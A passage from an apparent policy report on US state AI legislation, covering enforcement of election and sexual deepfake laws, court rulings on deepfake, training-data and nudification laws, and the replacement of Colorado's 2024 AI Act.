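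News of the ruling came on November 25, sixteen weeks after the complaint and after voters had approved Proposition NN. The law's protected period lasts 90 days, so even a win for Kipp would have come too late to affect the vote.

#### Montana and Oregon

In Montana, political opponents filed three complaints about mailers from a committee run by a former legislator, Dan Bartel. The mailers used AI images to mock legislators' votes. One image showed money pouring from a gasoline pump to criticize a vote for higher gas taxes. In August the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, Christopher Gallus, concluded that the images were satire and said he would dismiss all three complaints.

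The announcement came a day before a federal judge was due to hear Bartel's request to block the law. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), a press release from Bartel's lawyers, suggests that the state was trying to avoid a ruling. The lawyers have an interest in that interpretation, but they have a point about the delay. The complaints against Bartel had been pending for months, and a pending complaint can burden a speaker even if no penalty follows.

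Oregon has a similar case. Jonathan Lockwood, who lost a primary for Congress, ran ads that showed Representative Janelle Bynum and Governor Tina Kotek with glowing red eyes, chasing frightened children. Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) reports that the Secretary of State opened an investigation in July, the first under a 2024 law that requires disclosure. Lockwood told officials that the ads were too outlandish for anyone to believe. He could be fined up to $10,000, but the investigation cannot affect the primary.

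#### Arizona

Arizona has two election deepfake statutes, and both offer very little to a candidate who wins in court. One requires a label on deepfakes of candidates within 90 days of an election. A judge can fine a violator $10 for each day the content stays up without a label, or $900 for 90 days, according to Arizona Capitol Times' *Arizona candidates turn to AI to generate campaign content* (2026). The other statute, the Arizona Legislature's *Digital impersonation of candidate or other person*, lets a candidate or any other citizen ask a court to declare that an image is fake. With some exceptions, that declaration is the only remedy, and the judge cannot order anyone to take the image down.

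The design is deliberate. One defense of it, which Axios quoted in 2024, is that nobody can get a deepfake off the internet anyway, so a candidate gains more from being able to tell voters that a court agreed it was fake. A law that works this way is close to openly symbolic because it produces a statement, and that statement helps the candidate only if it comes before people vote.

Chaplik was the first person known to use either statute. In a suit filed 12 days before the July primary, he objected to a political committee's signs, which showed an unlabeled AI image of him in a "Worker Power" shirt. Phoenix New Times' *Joseph Chaplik sues for defamation over dark-money PAC's attack ads* reports that neither its reporter nor Gregg Leslie, the director of a First Amendment clinic at Arizona State University, could find an earlier case. The suit also claims defamation, which is a general law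 and allows ordinary damages. Leslie thought the suit might be aimed more at countering the ads than at winning in court. The committee had paid $60,000 in June for digital ads against Chaplik, so the possible fine for the missing label was not a serious cost to it.

Arizona also had a dispute about "Democrats for Biggs" signs, which supported Andy Biggs, the Republican candidate for governor. Rummel and Barchenger (2026), in *Arizona Democratic lawmaker*, report that Lorena Austin, a Democratic legislator, said images from the campaign were fake. Beck (2026), in *Complaints filed against Turning Point's 'Democrats for Biggs' campaign signs*, reports complaints to the Secretary of State about the signs. Both deepfake statutes work through a judge, so those complaints may well rest on other campaign rules, and they are not among the 15 above.

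#### Letters from lawyers

The disputes in Wisconsin and Washington never became formal complaints, as far as news reports show. Lawyers for Rebecca Cooke, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Wisconsin, told Van Orden to stop posting AI videos that showed her saying things she hadn't said. In one, a fake Cooke says she wants to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible." Van Orden responded with an AI-generated duck yelling "cease and desist."

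In Washington, Senate Democrats wrote to a Republican committee about a mailer that showed their candidate, Michael Shepard, holding a match to a man's back pocket as money spilled out. According to *Republican-backed PAC accused of violating Washington AI ad law* (Santos, 2026), a lawsuit would have required Shepard to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the image realistically depicted something that never happened and left a fundamentally different impression from the original. The Republican senator who runs the committee said that nobody on Earth believed Shepard was setting people's pants on fire, and the defense would probably have rested entirely on that argument.

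Walker reports that a Democratic candidate in North Carolina sent a lawyer's letter over AI ads in August, though that state has no law on the subject. Since candidates can send such letters without a statute, the letters are weak evidence that the deepfake laws gave candidates any new power.

### Why the election complaints produced so little

Campaigns can easily avoid penalties under these laws by labeling an ad or making it so absurd that it counts as parody. Detection was not the problem, because campaign ads are public and the person depicted has a motive to complain and lawyers to do it.

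Some campaigns do label their AI ads. In Michigan, an AI version of Attorney General Dana Nessel closed a Republican candidate's ad by telling viewers that state law required her to say the video was fake. Hermani (2026), in *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?*, reports that the ad showed the candidate driving a tractor toward a fallen Governor Gretchen Whitmer. The ad met the label requirement, and a law that requires only disclosure can't prevent such shocking content. Walker cites Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, who says that such ads can work even on viewers who know they are fake. If O'Connor is right, a perfectly enforced label law would reduce deception but leave much of the damage to a candidate's reputation, which legislators also told committees they were worried about.

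Because of the label and parody rules, the laws cover only realistic fakes with no label. The Kramer call would have qualified if the state had had a label law. The Cooke videos might qualify too, since they attribute statements to her, and a complaint about them would have tested Wisconsin's law better than one about a cartoon. Maryland's single violation was an ad that gave voters wrong information, according to WCBM's *SUN* (2026), a Baltimore radio station's version of a newspaper story. That is closer to the long-standing problem of misleading voters than to faking a politician.

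The size of the fine also matters. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 220 AI-generated ads nationwide through October 11, with $137 million spent on them, or about $620,000 each. Santos notes that the count is almost certainly too low. Oregon's maximum fine of $10,000 is less than 2 percent of that average. The same fine could deter a small campaign sending a local mailer, which costs far less, but a national committee could treat it as a minor expense even if it expected to pay every time.

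### Arrests over sexual deepfakes

Nobody can give a comparable list for sexual deepfakes, partly because of how states wrote the laws. In September 2025, Arizona extended its existing crime of disclosing intimate images to cover realistic pictures, according to the law firm Orrick's tracker of state AI laws, which lists the crime as a class 1 misdemeanor. Virginia made a similar change in 2019. Convictions over fake images and real photographs now fall under the same section number, so court statistics don't distinguish them unless a clerk records the difference. Many suspects are also minors, whose court records are usually closed.

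What remains is a scattering of cases that police, prosecutors or journalists made public. Three of them show the range of charges:

- In December 2023, police in Miami arrested two boys, aged 13 and 14, over AI-made nude images of classmates. They charged the boys with felonies under a 2022 Florida law against sharing altered sexual images without consent.
- In December 2024, prosecutors in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, charged two teenagers over several hundred fake nude images of about 60 girls. They relied mainly on the older crime of sexual abuse of children. A juvenile court later put both boys on probation.
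- In 2025, the sheriff's office in Lafourche Parish, Louisiana, charged two boys with ten counts each under a new state law on sharing AI-made images of other people.

In Florida and Louisiana, the police used a statute written for altered or AI-made images, while Pennsylvania prosecutors brought charges without one. These cases show that states can act on sexual deepfakes, but not how often they do, because a case that a detective drops or a school handles quietly rarely makes the news. All three come from schools, where the suspects and victims know one another and the pictures are on phones the police can seize. An adult stranger who posts from an anonymous account is much harder to catch, and these cases offer little evidence of whether the police would find him. All the suspects were people accused of making or sharing the pictures, and none were companies whose software can produce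 them.

### The federal law

The Take It Down Act, which became federal law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. It covers realistic AI-made images, which it calls "digital forgeries." The maximum sentence is two years in prison when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, websites have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement. Axios reports that advocates have complained that sites handle removals inconsistently. It also reports a prediction that strong enforcement will take litigation.

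The first conviction under the Take It Down Act appears to have come in April 2026, less than a year after the act became law. A man in Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking, and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. The last two are older crimes with much longer maximum sentences. He would probably have gone to prison without the act, but it let prosecutors charge the publication of fake images of adults as a separate crime, without having to show that it was part of a pattern of harassment.

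Federal cases should eventually be easier to count, since the Justice Department announces many of them and a statute requires federal courts to publish sentencing data. For now, a single plea is a weak basis for comparing federal and state enforcement. In that case, as in Pennsylvania, prosecutors turned to crimes they already knew how to prove.

### Why the two records differ

Arizona's legislature dealt with election deepfakes and sexual deepfakes within about two years and set very different penalties. Leaving the label off an election deepfake carries a penalty of $10 a day, while disclosing a sexual one is a misdemeanor that can bring up to six months in jail. Legislators evidently saw unlabeled election deepfakes as a matter between politicians rather than a crime.

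Sexual deepfake laws were much easier to enforce because they extended existing crimes. Police departments already had some experience with cases about private sexual photographs and child sexual abuse material, including how to get a warrant for a phone and what evidence a prosecutor will want. Adding AI-made images to the definition gave detectives one more thing to look for in those cases. Enforcement of election deepfake laws mostly fell to election offices, which are used to handling late filings and missing disclaimers, or to candidates, who had to hire their own lawyers.

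It also matters whether the victim is identifiable and still wants to pursue the case months later. Candidates are identifiable, but their interest in an ad mostly ends on Election Day, and some may want the publicity of a complaint more than a ruling. A teenager whose classmates have passed around a fake nude picture has just as much reason to cooperate with the police a year later.

Free speech law also makes laws against political deepfakes harder to enforce than laws against sexual ones. Political speech gets the strongest protection, so legislatures exempted satire and allowed a label as a defense, and judges have still blocked some of the laws. A label does not help someone who shares a sexual deepfake, because the victim still has not consented. The highest courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent. A defendant could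 argue that those rulings rest on privacy and that a fake picture reveals nothing private. The argument has some merit, but to accept it a judge would have to find that victims have less protection when the picture is fake. Laws against sexual images that show no real person are easier to challenge, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the government could not ban computer-generated sexual images of children as child pornography unless the images were obscene or involved a real child.

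The election laws may also have produced no penalties because few campaigns broke them. Officials in Maryland reported few AI deepfakes, and many of the ads elsewhere were labeled or obviously ridiculous. In that case, the laws would have done better than the number of penalties suggests. But compliance can't be the whole explanation, because Arizona's statutes went without a known case for two years even though candidates there were posting AI images without clear labels. One state senator posted two fake pictures of the Secretary of State, in handcuffs and in front of an angry judge, and clearly labeled only one of them. The two complaints still pending in Colorado could help settle the question if they concern realistic fakes, because a hearing officer could not dismiss those as jokes.

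## What have the courts done to state AI laws?

Federal judges have ruled against election deepfake laws in California, Hawaii and Montana. So far, judges have mostly declined to block other kinds of AI law, including California's rule on training data, Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" (making a clothed person in a picture look naked) and New York's notice requirement for personalized prices. The main exception is Colorado's AI Act, which a court put on hold in April 2026 after xAI sued.

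Most of these cases are pre-enforcement challenges, in which the plaintiffs sued before the state had punished them under the law. To have standing, they first had to show a credible threat that someone would enforce the law against them. In theory, this requirement should make it harder to challenge a law that has never been enforced.

### Three grounds for a challenge

Most challengers rely on the First Amendment, and the outcome often depends on how strictly the judge reviews the law. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards:

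- Strict scrutiny is the default for a law that depends on what a speaker says. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely can.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. Under the Supreme Court's *Central Hudson* test, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- *Zauderer* review, named after another Supreme Court case, applies to some statements that a state makes businesses publish. The statement must be factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive this test.

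The second ground is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996. It generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, and it overrides state laws that conflict with it. Platforms can use it against laws that require them to remove content. Section 230 may not protect a chatbot company, because it covers only material that someone else provides, and the company's own model writes the replies.

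The third ground is the Constitution's grant of power over interstate trade to Congress. Courts infer from it that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses, or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify, a limit known as the dormant Commerce Clause. An AI developer can argue that it offers one model to the whole country, so a California rule in effect governs what it sells in Ohio. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although nearly all the pork came from other states.

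None of the rulings in the table below rests on the commerce ground. In the nearest example, which is not an AI case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana (2023) blocked the state's ban on TikTok after finding that the plaintiffs would probably win on every claim, including one under the Commerce Clause. A statewide ban on one company's app is much cruder than most AI statutes, so the ruling is weak evidence of how courts would treat them.

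### The main rulings

| Law | Ruling | Deciding ground | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2655, on platforms that host election deepfakes | Permanent injunction, August 20, 2025 | Section 230 | State cannot enforce it against X or Rumble |
| California AB 2839, on people who post election deepfakes | Permanent injunction, August 29, 2025 | First Amendment, vagueness | State cannot enforce it against three plaintiffs |
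| New York algorithmic pricing law | Challenge dismissed, October 2025 | First Amendment | In force |
| Minnesota election deepfake ban | X's Section 230 claim dismissed, December 2, 2025 | No standing | In force |
| Hawaii Act 191, on election deepfakes | Permanent injunction, January 30, 2026 | First Amendment | State cannot enforce it |
| Minnesota election deepfake ban | Appeals court upheld the refusal of an injunction, February 9, 2026 | Delay, and no standing for one plaintiff | In force, constitutionality undecided |
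| California AB 2013, on training data | Injunction denied, March 4, 2026 | First Amendment | In force, appeal pending |
| Minnesota nudification ban | Injunction denied, September 4, 2026 | No final ruling | In force |
| Montana SB 25, on election deepfakes | Preliminary injunction, September 16, 2026 | First Amendment | State cannot enforce it against two plaintiffs |

Several of the court orders against these election laws are much narrower than people often suggest when they say the laws were struck down. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to block a government policy for everyone rather than just for the people who sued. The order on California's AB 2839 protects only Christopher Kohls, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and a third content creator, Kelly Chang Rickert. It binds state officials, but the law also lets private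 citizens sue. Another satirist might have to bring a separate case, though with a very good chance of winning. The rulings against California and Hawaii still stood in August 2026.

### Why the election laws lost

In July 2024 Kohls posted a parody campaign ad with an AI imitation of Vice President Kamala Harris's voice. Governor Gavin Newsom responded that this kind of manipulation "should be illegal" (Spoto, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). He signed AB 2839 on September 17, and Kohls sued the same day (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Kohls v. Bonta*, 2024). Judge John Mendez blocked the law two weeks later.

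AB 2839 covered realistic altered media that was likely to harm a candidate's prospects or falsely undermine confidence in an election. Anyone who received such media could sue the person who posted or reposted it. Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California agreed in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025) that the state had a compelling interest in honest elections, and mentioned the fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire. He still found that the law failed strict scrutiny, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that flattered one, and because California had not shown that defamation law, fact-checking or public education would be inadequate.

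Mendez also found the law too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please the candidate's supporters and offend everyone else, so nobody could predict whether it would harm the campaign. At oral argument, the state's lawyer took no position on whether the Harris video broke the law.

The order suggests that a narrower law might survive if it banned only false statements about when, where or how to vote, or if it allowed only candidates who had suffered actual harm to sue. A law about voting procedures could cover some of the most damaging fakes, but it would not cover most of the ads that politicians complained about in 2026.

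As a fallback, California argued that AB 2839 allowed satire as long as it carried a label. The state compared the label to campaign donor disclosures, which judges review more leniently. Mendez rejected the comparison, partly because a label of the required size could fill the whole screen, and wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke." The state then asked him to drop the size rule and keep the label requirement. He refused because that would have left a law requiring labels on jokes but not on fakes meant to deceive.

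Hawaii's Act 191 went further, with criminal penalties as well as lawsuits, and had no exemption for satire. Judge Shanlyn Park ruled against it three days before it was due to apply to the 2026 elections. The state's expert had accepted that teaching people to spot fakes would help but said it would take more resources than a ban. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) rejected that argument because a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. This is a serious problem for bans that legislators pass without a budget, because a judge may ask why the state did not pay for teaching instead.

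A label requirement on political speech has fared no better in court than a ban. According to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), Montana's SB 25 requires a disclaimer on AI content that depicts a candidate or party with intent to injure their reputation or otherwise deceive voters. State Senator Janet Ellis, its main sponsor, told KTVQ that it "just requires disclosure" (*Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*, 2026), but Judge Susan Watters applied strict scrutiny and found that the law probably fails it.

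Colorado's law has a better chance of surviving in court because it exempts satire outright. But the Independence Institute used that exemption to get the complaint about its fake cashier video dismissed. A broad exemption protects a law from being struck down but also makes it easier for campaigns to evade.

### Platforms and Section 230

AB 2655 required large platforms to remove certain election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, according to the Washington Examiner. X and the video site Rumble sued, and Mendez ruled that Section 230 overrode the law. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) does not decide the First Amendment claims, because the federal statute was enough to resolve the case.

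The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit came to a similar conclusion about Texas's HB 18 (the SCOPE Act), which is not an AI law. It held that Section 230 overrides the law's duty to monitor and filter what minors see. HB 18 is one of the two laws that Texas is using against OpenAI, though the state may rely on parts of it that the ruling does not affect.

Texas's SB 441, which sets its own 72-hour deadline for removing sexual deepfakes, looks vulnerable to the same argument when the defendant merely hosts the picture. The removal duty in the federal Take It Down Act is much less vulnerable because Congress wrote Section 230 and can make exceptions to it.

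### Is an unused law harder to challenge?

The Montana case shows how enforcement can help a challenger. AI Challenge Watch, a site that follows AI litigation, dates the first complaint in the docket about Dan Bartel's mailers to April 20, 2026 (*Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, 2026). On April 29, the state's Commissioner of Political Practices wrote to Bartel to announce an investigation and set a deadline for a reply. Bartel and his committee sued a week later. Lutey reports that Watters considered their fear of enforcement legitimate because of the complaints and the commissioner's actions. The commissioner later promised to dismiss the complaints, but that did not end the case.

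X lost its challenge to Minnesota's deepfake ban for lack of standing. The ban applies to someone who spreads a deepfake knowingly or with reckless disregard, and with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. Judge Laura Provinzino found no sign that X had such an intent, and X's lawyer conceded the point in court, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* (2025). Goldman's *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet* quotes passages that portray X as a passive host that leaves corrections to its users. Prosecutions of individual users would not have given X standing. The ruling did not address X's First Amendment claim.

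California and Hawaii are the clearest evidence that standing does not depend simply on whether a law has been enforced. Nobody could have enforced AB 2839 by the day Newsom signed it, yet Kohls's suit succeeded. The governor had publicly condemned his video, and the state argued that a voter could have taken it for real, so the law could have applied to him.

In Hawaii, Park applied a test from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Under this test, a court considers whether officials have threatened the plaintiff, promised not to enforce the law, or enforced it before. Hawaii said that Act 191 did not cover The Babylon Bee's satire but never promised not to enforce it against the site, which was enough for the site to challenge the law in advance. Park added that candidates and voter groups could also sue to enforce the law. A private right of action therefore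 makes a law easier to challenge in advance as well as easier to enforce.

A law that only private people can enforce may be very hard to challenge before it is used, because a plaintiff who wants to block a law normally sues the official who would enforce it. When Texas left enforcement of its 2021 abortion law to private citizens, the Supreme Court threw out most of the suit that abortion providers had brought to stop it. California's companion chatbot law, which relies on suits by injured users, might get some of the same protection, though far from all of it if the attorney general can act through the Unfair Competition Law.

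Disuse also protected Minnesota's law, though less directly. State Representative Mary Franson had reposted Kohls's Harris video without a label, and the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Minnesota, agreed that she had standing. But she had voted for the law in 2023 and then waited more than 16 months to ask for a preliminary injunction, and the court refused one because of the delay (Colloton 2026, *Kohls v. Ellison*). People have little reason to sue over a law that nobody is using, but if they wait, a judge may decide that the matter isn't urgent. Franson can still seek a permanent injunction.

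Kohls lost on standing in the same case. The judges reasoned that he labeled his videos as parodies, so they were not deepfakes under Minnesota's definition. The ruling suggests that he can go on posting them, but state courts decide what a state law means and could disagree. His lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) asked for a rehearing in March, arguing that the ban has no exception for labels and that the word "parody" appeared in the title, not in the video.

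These cases suggest that enforcement helps a challenger establish standing but is often unnecessary. The wording of the law and the state's refusal to promise not to enforce it can be enough. The choice of court may matter more than either. California, Hawaii and Montana are all in the Ninth Circuit, where courts lean strongly toward finding standing in free speech cases. The Eighth Circuit required a "clear showing" at the injunction stage that Kohls was likely to have standing.

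States can also avoid a lawsuit by promising not to enforce a law against the plaintiff. The statute remains law but becomes symbolic for that plaintiff, and a regulator who makes many such promises will have few people left to enforce it against.

A flawed early attempt at enforcement can also lead to a court case. *Democrat AG Targeted a Content Creator for Bashing Leftist Candidate* (Charles, 2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall, reports that in September 2026 a judge blocked the Vermont attorney general's investigation of a satirical AI video about a Democratic candidate. As in Montana, the state had only begun to investigate.

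### Disclosures about AI products

California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a summary of their training data, covering its general sources, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted material, personal information, or text and images made by AI. xAI sued around the time the law took effect in January 2026. Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI an injunction on March 4.

Sokhansanj and Arnold explain Bernal's reasoning. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, a law that makes a company publish something gets strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. Bernal decided that the summaries probably were commercial speech because they help customers compare AI models. xAI argued that the state's real aim was to eliminate bias in training data, citing a legislative analysis. Bernal answered that the analysis's remark about bias came from a supporter's testimony, and that the law does not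 require developers to report on bias.

However, Bernal noted that the Supreme Court has used the most lenient test, *Zauderer*, mainly for misleading advertising, so he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test to California's law. He thought it was too early to tell whether the law requires more than it needs to, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning in the end. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

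The Ninth Circuit's earlier decisions are mixed. In 2019 it upheld a city's rule that phone shops must warn customers about radiation limits. In 2024 it blocked two California laws, one that made social media companies report on how they handle hate speech and misinformation, and one that made online services assess risks to children. Sokhansanj and Arnold see a rough pattern in which judges are more comfortable with rules about how a product works than with rules that make a company criticize its product or take a position on a disputed subject.

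New York's pricing law fits the pattern. In October 2025 Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed a retail trade group's challenge to the law because he found that the notice it requires states a plain fact about how a business set a price. A law requiring a chatbot to remind users that it is software should be about as safe in court, but one requiring a company to rate its own model for bias would be much easier to challenge.

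The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a page on the free speech organization's brief in the appeal, makes the broader case for lenient review. The institute argues that a few large companies control what the public can learn about generative AI, and that rules requiring accurate information about a product serve free speech by helping people make informed choices as consumers and citizens. It also sees no sign that AB 2013 unduly burdens xAI.

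The best reply is that a legislature can demand particular facts to embarrass a company or push it to change its product. For this reason, some judges would limit *Zauderer* to disclosures that correct deception. That concern seems a poor fit for AB 2013, which lets developers describe their data in general terms. But that freedom also makes it hard to say when a vague summary breaks the law. If legislators require more detail, the law will be easier to enforce, but xAI will have a better argument that it goes too far.

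### Minnesota's nudification ban

Bans unrelated to politics can also survive, at least for now. Three days before Minnesota's nudification ban took effect on August 1, 2026, xAI asked a federal court to block it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) refused an emergency order because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) reports that on September 4 the judge also denied xAI an injunction that would have lasted through the lawsuit.

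xAI is attacking the law as a whole, which is a difficult way to win. Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Moody v. NetChoice*, a judge must weigh a law's unconstitutional uses against its legitimate ones. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) argues that xAI has effectively conceded that there are many legitimate uses, and fake sexual images of children are an obvious example. In California, Mendez skipped the weighing because AB 2839 discriminated by viewpoint in every case it covered. The state also argues that xAI cannot sue on behalf of its users, according to MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026).

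The subject of the speech therefore predicts the results better than whether a law bans speech or requires a label. Every ruling that reached the First Amendment question on an election law went against the state, including the one on Montana's label requirement. The states have kept their laws on price notices and training data, and Minnesota has kept its ban on nudification, though only the New York case has produced more than an early ruling.

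### Challengers choose their targets

Judges have ruled on free speech grounds against the election deepfake laws of only three of the 31 states that have them. Many of the others may be unconstitutional, but no court has said so. The Eighth Circuit, the only appeals court known to have considered such a law, avoided the constitutional question. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Almost Every First-Generation State AI Law Has Failed* (2026) reprints part of an article whose headline is greatly overstated.

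The three laws that lost in court are not a random sample, because lawyers look for a badly written law, a sympathetic plaintiff and a favorable court. The same few challengers also appear repeatedly. Kohls sued in California and Minnesota, and The Babylon Bee sued in California and Hawaii. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute represented plaintiffs in California, Minnesota and Montana. Elon Musk's companies brought the cases over AB 2655, AB 2013 and the nudification ban, and the Minnesota case that X lost. Every ruling in the table except the New York one involves at least one of these challengers.

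Weak laws can also go unchallenged, because a company that can comply cheaply or expects no enforcement has little reason to pay lawyers to attack them. No reported ruling has found the Illinois interview law unconstitutional in its almost seven years in force, but that is poor evidence that it would survive a challenge.

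## Why did Colorado replace its AI Act before it took effect?

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, was the broadest AI law any state had passed, but it never took effect. Legislators postponed it in 2025 and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that starts on January 1, 2027. Critics of the original act included the governor who signed it and the attorney general who would have enforced it.

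### What the 2024 act required

The act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, an important decision about a Colorado resident's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. A factor was substantial if it helped with the decision and could have changed the result. A résumé score would have counted even if the employer gave it no more weight than an interview, although New York City's hiring law would not cover such a score.

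Companies that built these systems (developers) and companies that used them (deployers) had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination." This meant unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on race, sex, disability or another protected trait. Most of the other duties involved paperwork:

- Developers had to give deployers information about training data, known limitations and testing for bias.
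- Deployers had to run a risk management program and assess each system's impact every year, as well as within 90 days of a substantial change.
- Deployers had to tell people in advance that AI would play a part in a decision. If the decision went against someone, they had to give reasons, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal to a human if that was technically feasible.
- Any company that found its system had discriminated had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

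Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and could demand a company's impact assessments and other records. But a company that had met the act's other requirements was presumed to have taken reasonable care. A company also had a defense if it found and fixed a violation through its own testing, internal review or user feedback, and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework.

These protections disappointed people who wanted a strong law. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that the act had "very weak enforcement provisions." The ACLU of Colorado listed the presumption and the defense as obstacles to effective protection. Scherer also said the bill originated in model legislation from an HR technology company. Workday, which sells HR software, said it had worked with legislators in Connecticut and elsewhere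 but not in Colorado. However, the Colorado sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had drawn on Connecticut's bill, and Workday congratulated the governor when he signed Colorado's.

### Two years of attempts to change it

Connecticut's bill failed in 2024, reportedly after its governor threatened a veto. Many business groups wanted Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, to veto his state's version. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained that nobody had first studied which gaps existing laws left. Marshall (2024), writing for the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, proposed strengthening Colorado's civil rights laws instead. The Colorado Technology Association objected to the right of appeal. It argued that consumers would not know whether discrimination had caused a decision, so they could appeal any decision they disliked.

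Polis signed the bill on May 17, 2024, but wrote to legislators that he did so "with reservations." He worried about its effect on Colorado's technology industry and about a patchwork of state rules. Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* reports that he urged legislators to "significantly improve" the act before it took effect. He had told reporters that he was comfortable with the bill because its start date, February 1, 2026, left time for changes.

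Less than a month later, Governor Polis, the act's sponsor Rodriguez, and Attorney General Phil Weiser, its only enforcer, publicly promised to revise it, more than a year and a half before it was due to take effect. They wanted a narrower definition of AI and more focus on developers. They also wanted the attorney general to investigate problems after the fact, instead of requiring companies to make disclosures in advance.

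Rodriguez introduced the first rewrite, SB 25-318, in the spring of 2025. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *What's Next After Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law*, the bill would have delayed the act until 2027 and exempted certain small businesses until 2029. The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations* reports that business leaders thought the bill would add to their burdens in some respects, and consumer groups also objected to it. A Senate committee killed it on May 5, 2025.

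In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) asked the committee for a one-year delay if it could not fix the bill. He thought deployers should perhaps only have to disclose that they used AI, because many were ordinary organizations not ready to assess its impact. He also warned that the duties on deployers would create a "massive enforcement challenge" for his department. A year earlier, legislative analysts had estimated that his office could enforce the original act without new staff.

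Polis called a special session for August 2025. Senator Mark Baisley proposed repealing the act and relying on existing consumer protection law, but a committee rejected his proposal 3–2 on August 21, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25B-008* (2025). Talks on a compromise then collapsed. Rodriguez reduced another bill to a delay, and The Colorado Sun (2025) quotes him telling the Senate that it had become "impossible to iron out a path forward that works for everyone." The House first voted for a start date of October 1, 2026, then accepted the Senate's date of June 30 and passed the bill 48–14, according to The National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado's AI Act* (2025). Polis signed it on August 28.

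The act would take effect if legislators did nothing, so its supporters could reject weak amendments and wait. Opponents had enough votes to delay the act but not to repeal it.

### The lawsuit

xAI sued Weiser on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the new start date. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. xAI's main complaint was that the act would force developers to make their models reflect Colorado's opinions on subjects such as racial justice.

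The Justice Department moved to join the case against Colorado. It argued that the act violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups, which could push them to take race and sex into account, and by allowing some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The diversity argument had a clear basis in the text, because the definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." The disparity argument was weaker because the act covered only "unlawful" differences, though a company unsure which disparities were unlawful might have adjusted its system by race to be safe. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, connects the intervention to President Trump's task force on state AI laws.

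The parties then jointly asked the court to pause enforcement, and it did so on April 27. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) calls the order a temporary restraining order. Because Colorado had agreed to the pause, the order is weak evidence about whether the act was constitutional, though such orders usually suggest that a judge saw merit in the challenge. The state gave up very little by agreeing, because it was already trying to rewrite the act.

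Rodriguez's replacement bill, SB 26-189, appeared four days later. FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that the bill passed the Senate on May 7 and the House on May 9, and that Polis signed it on May 14. Baisley, who had sponsored the repeal bill, was a cosponsor.

The lawsuit cannot explain the earlier delay, and it may not explain the timing of the replacement, because legislators had to act before the session ended in May or let the act take effect in June. But it may have influenced the content of the new law, which omits both of the Justice Department's targets, the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the exception for diversity. Weiser had criticized the burden on deployers in 2025 but had not proposed dropping the duty altogether.

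### The old and new laws compared

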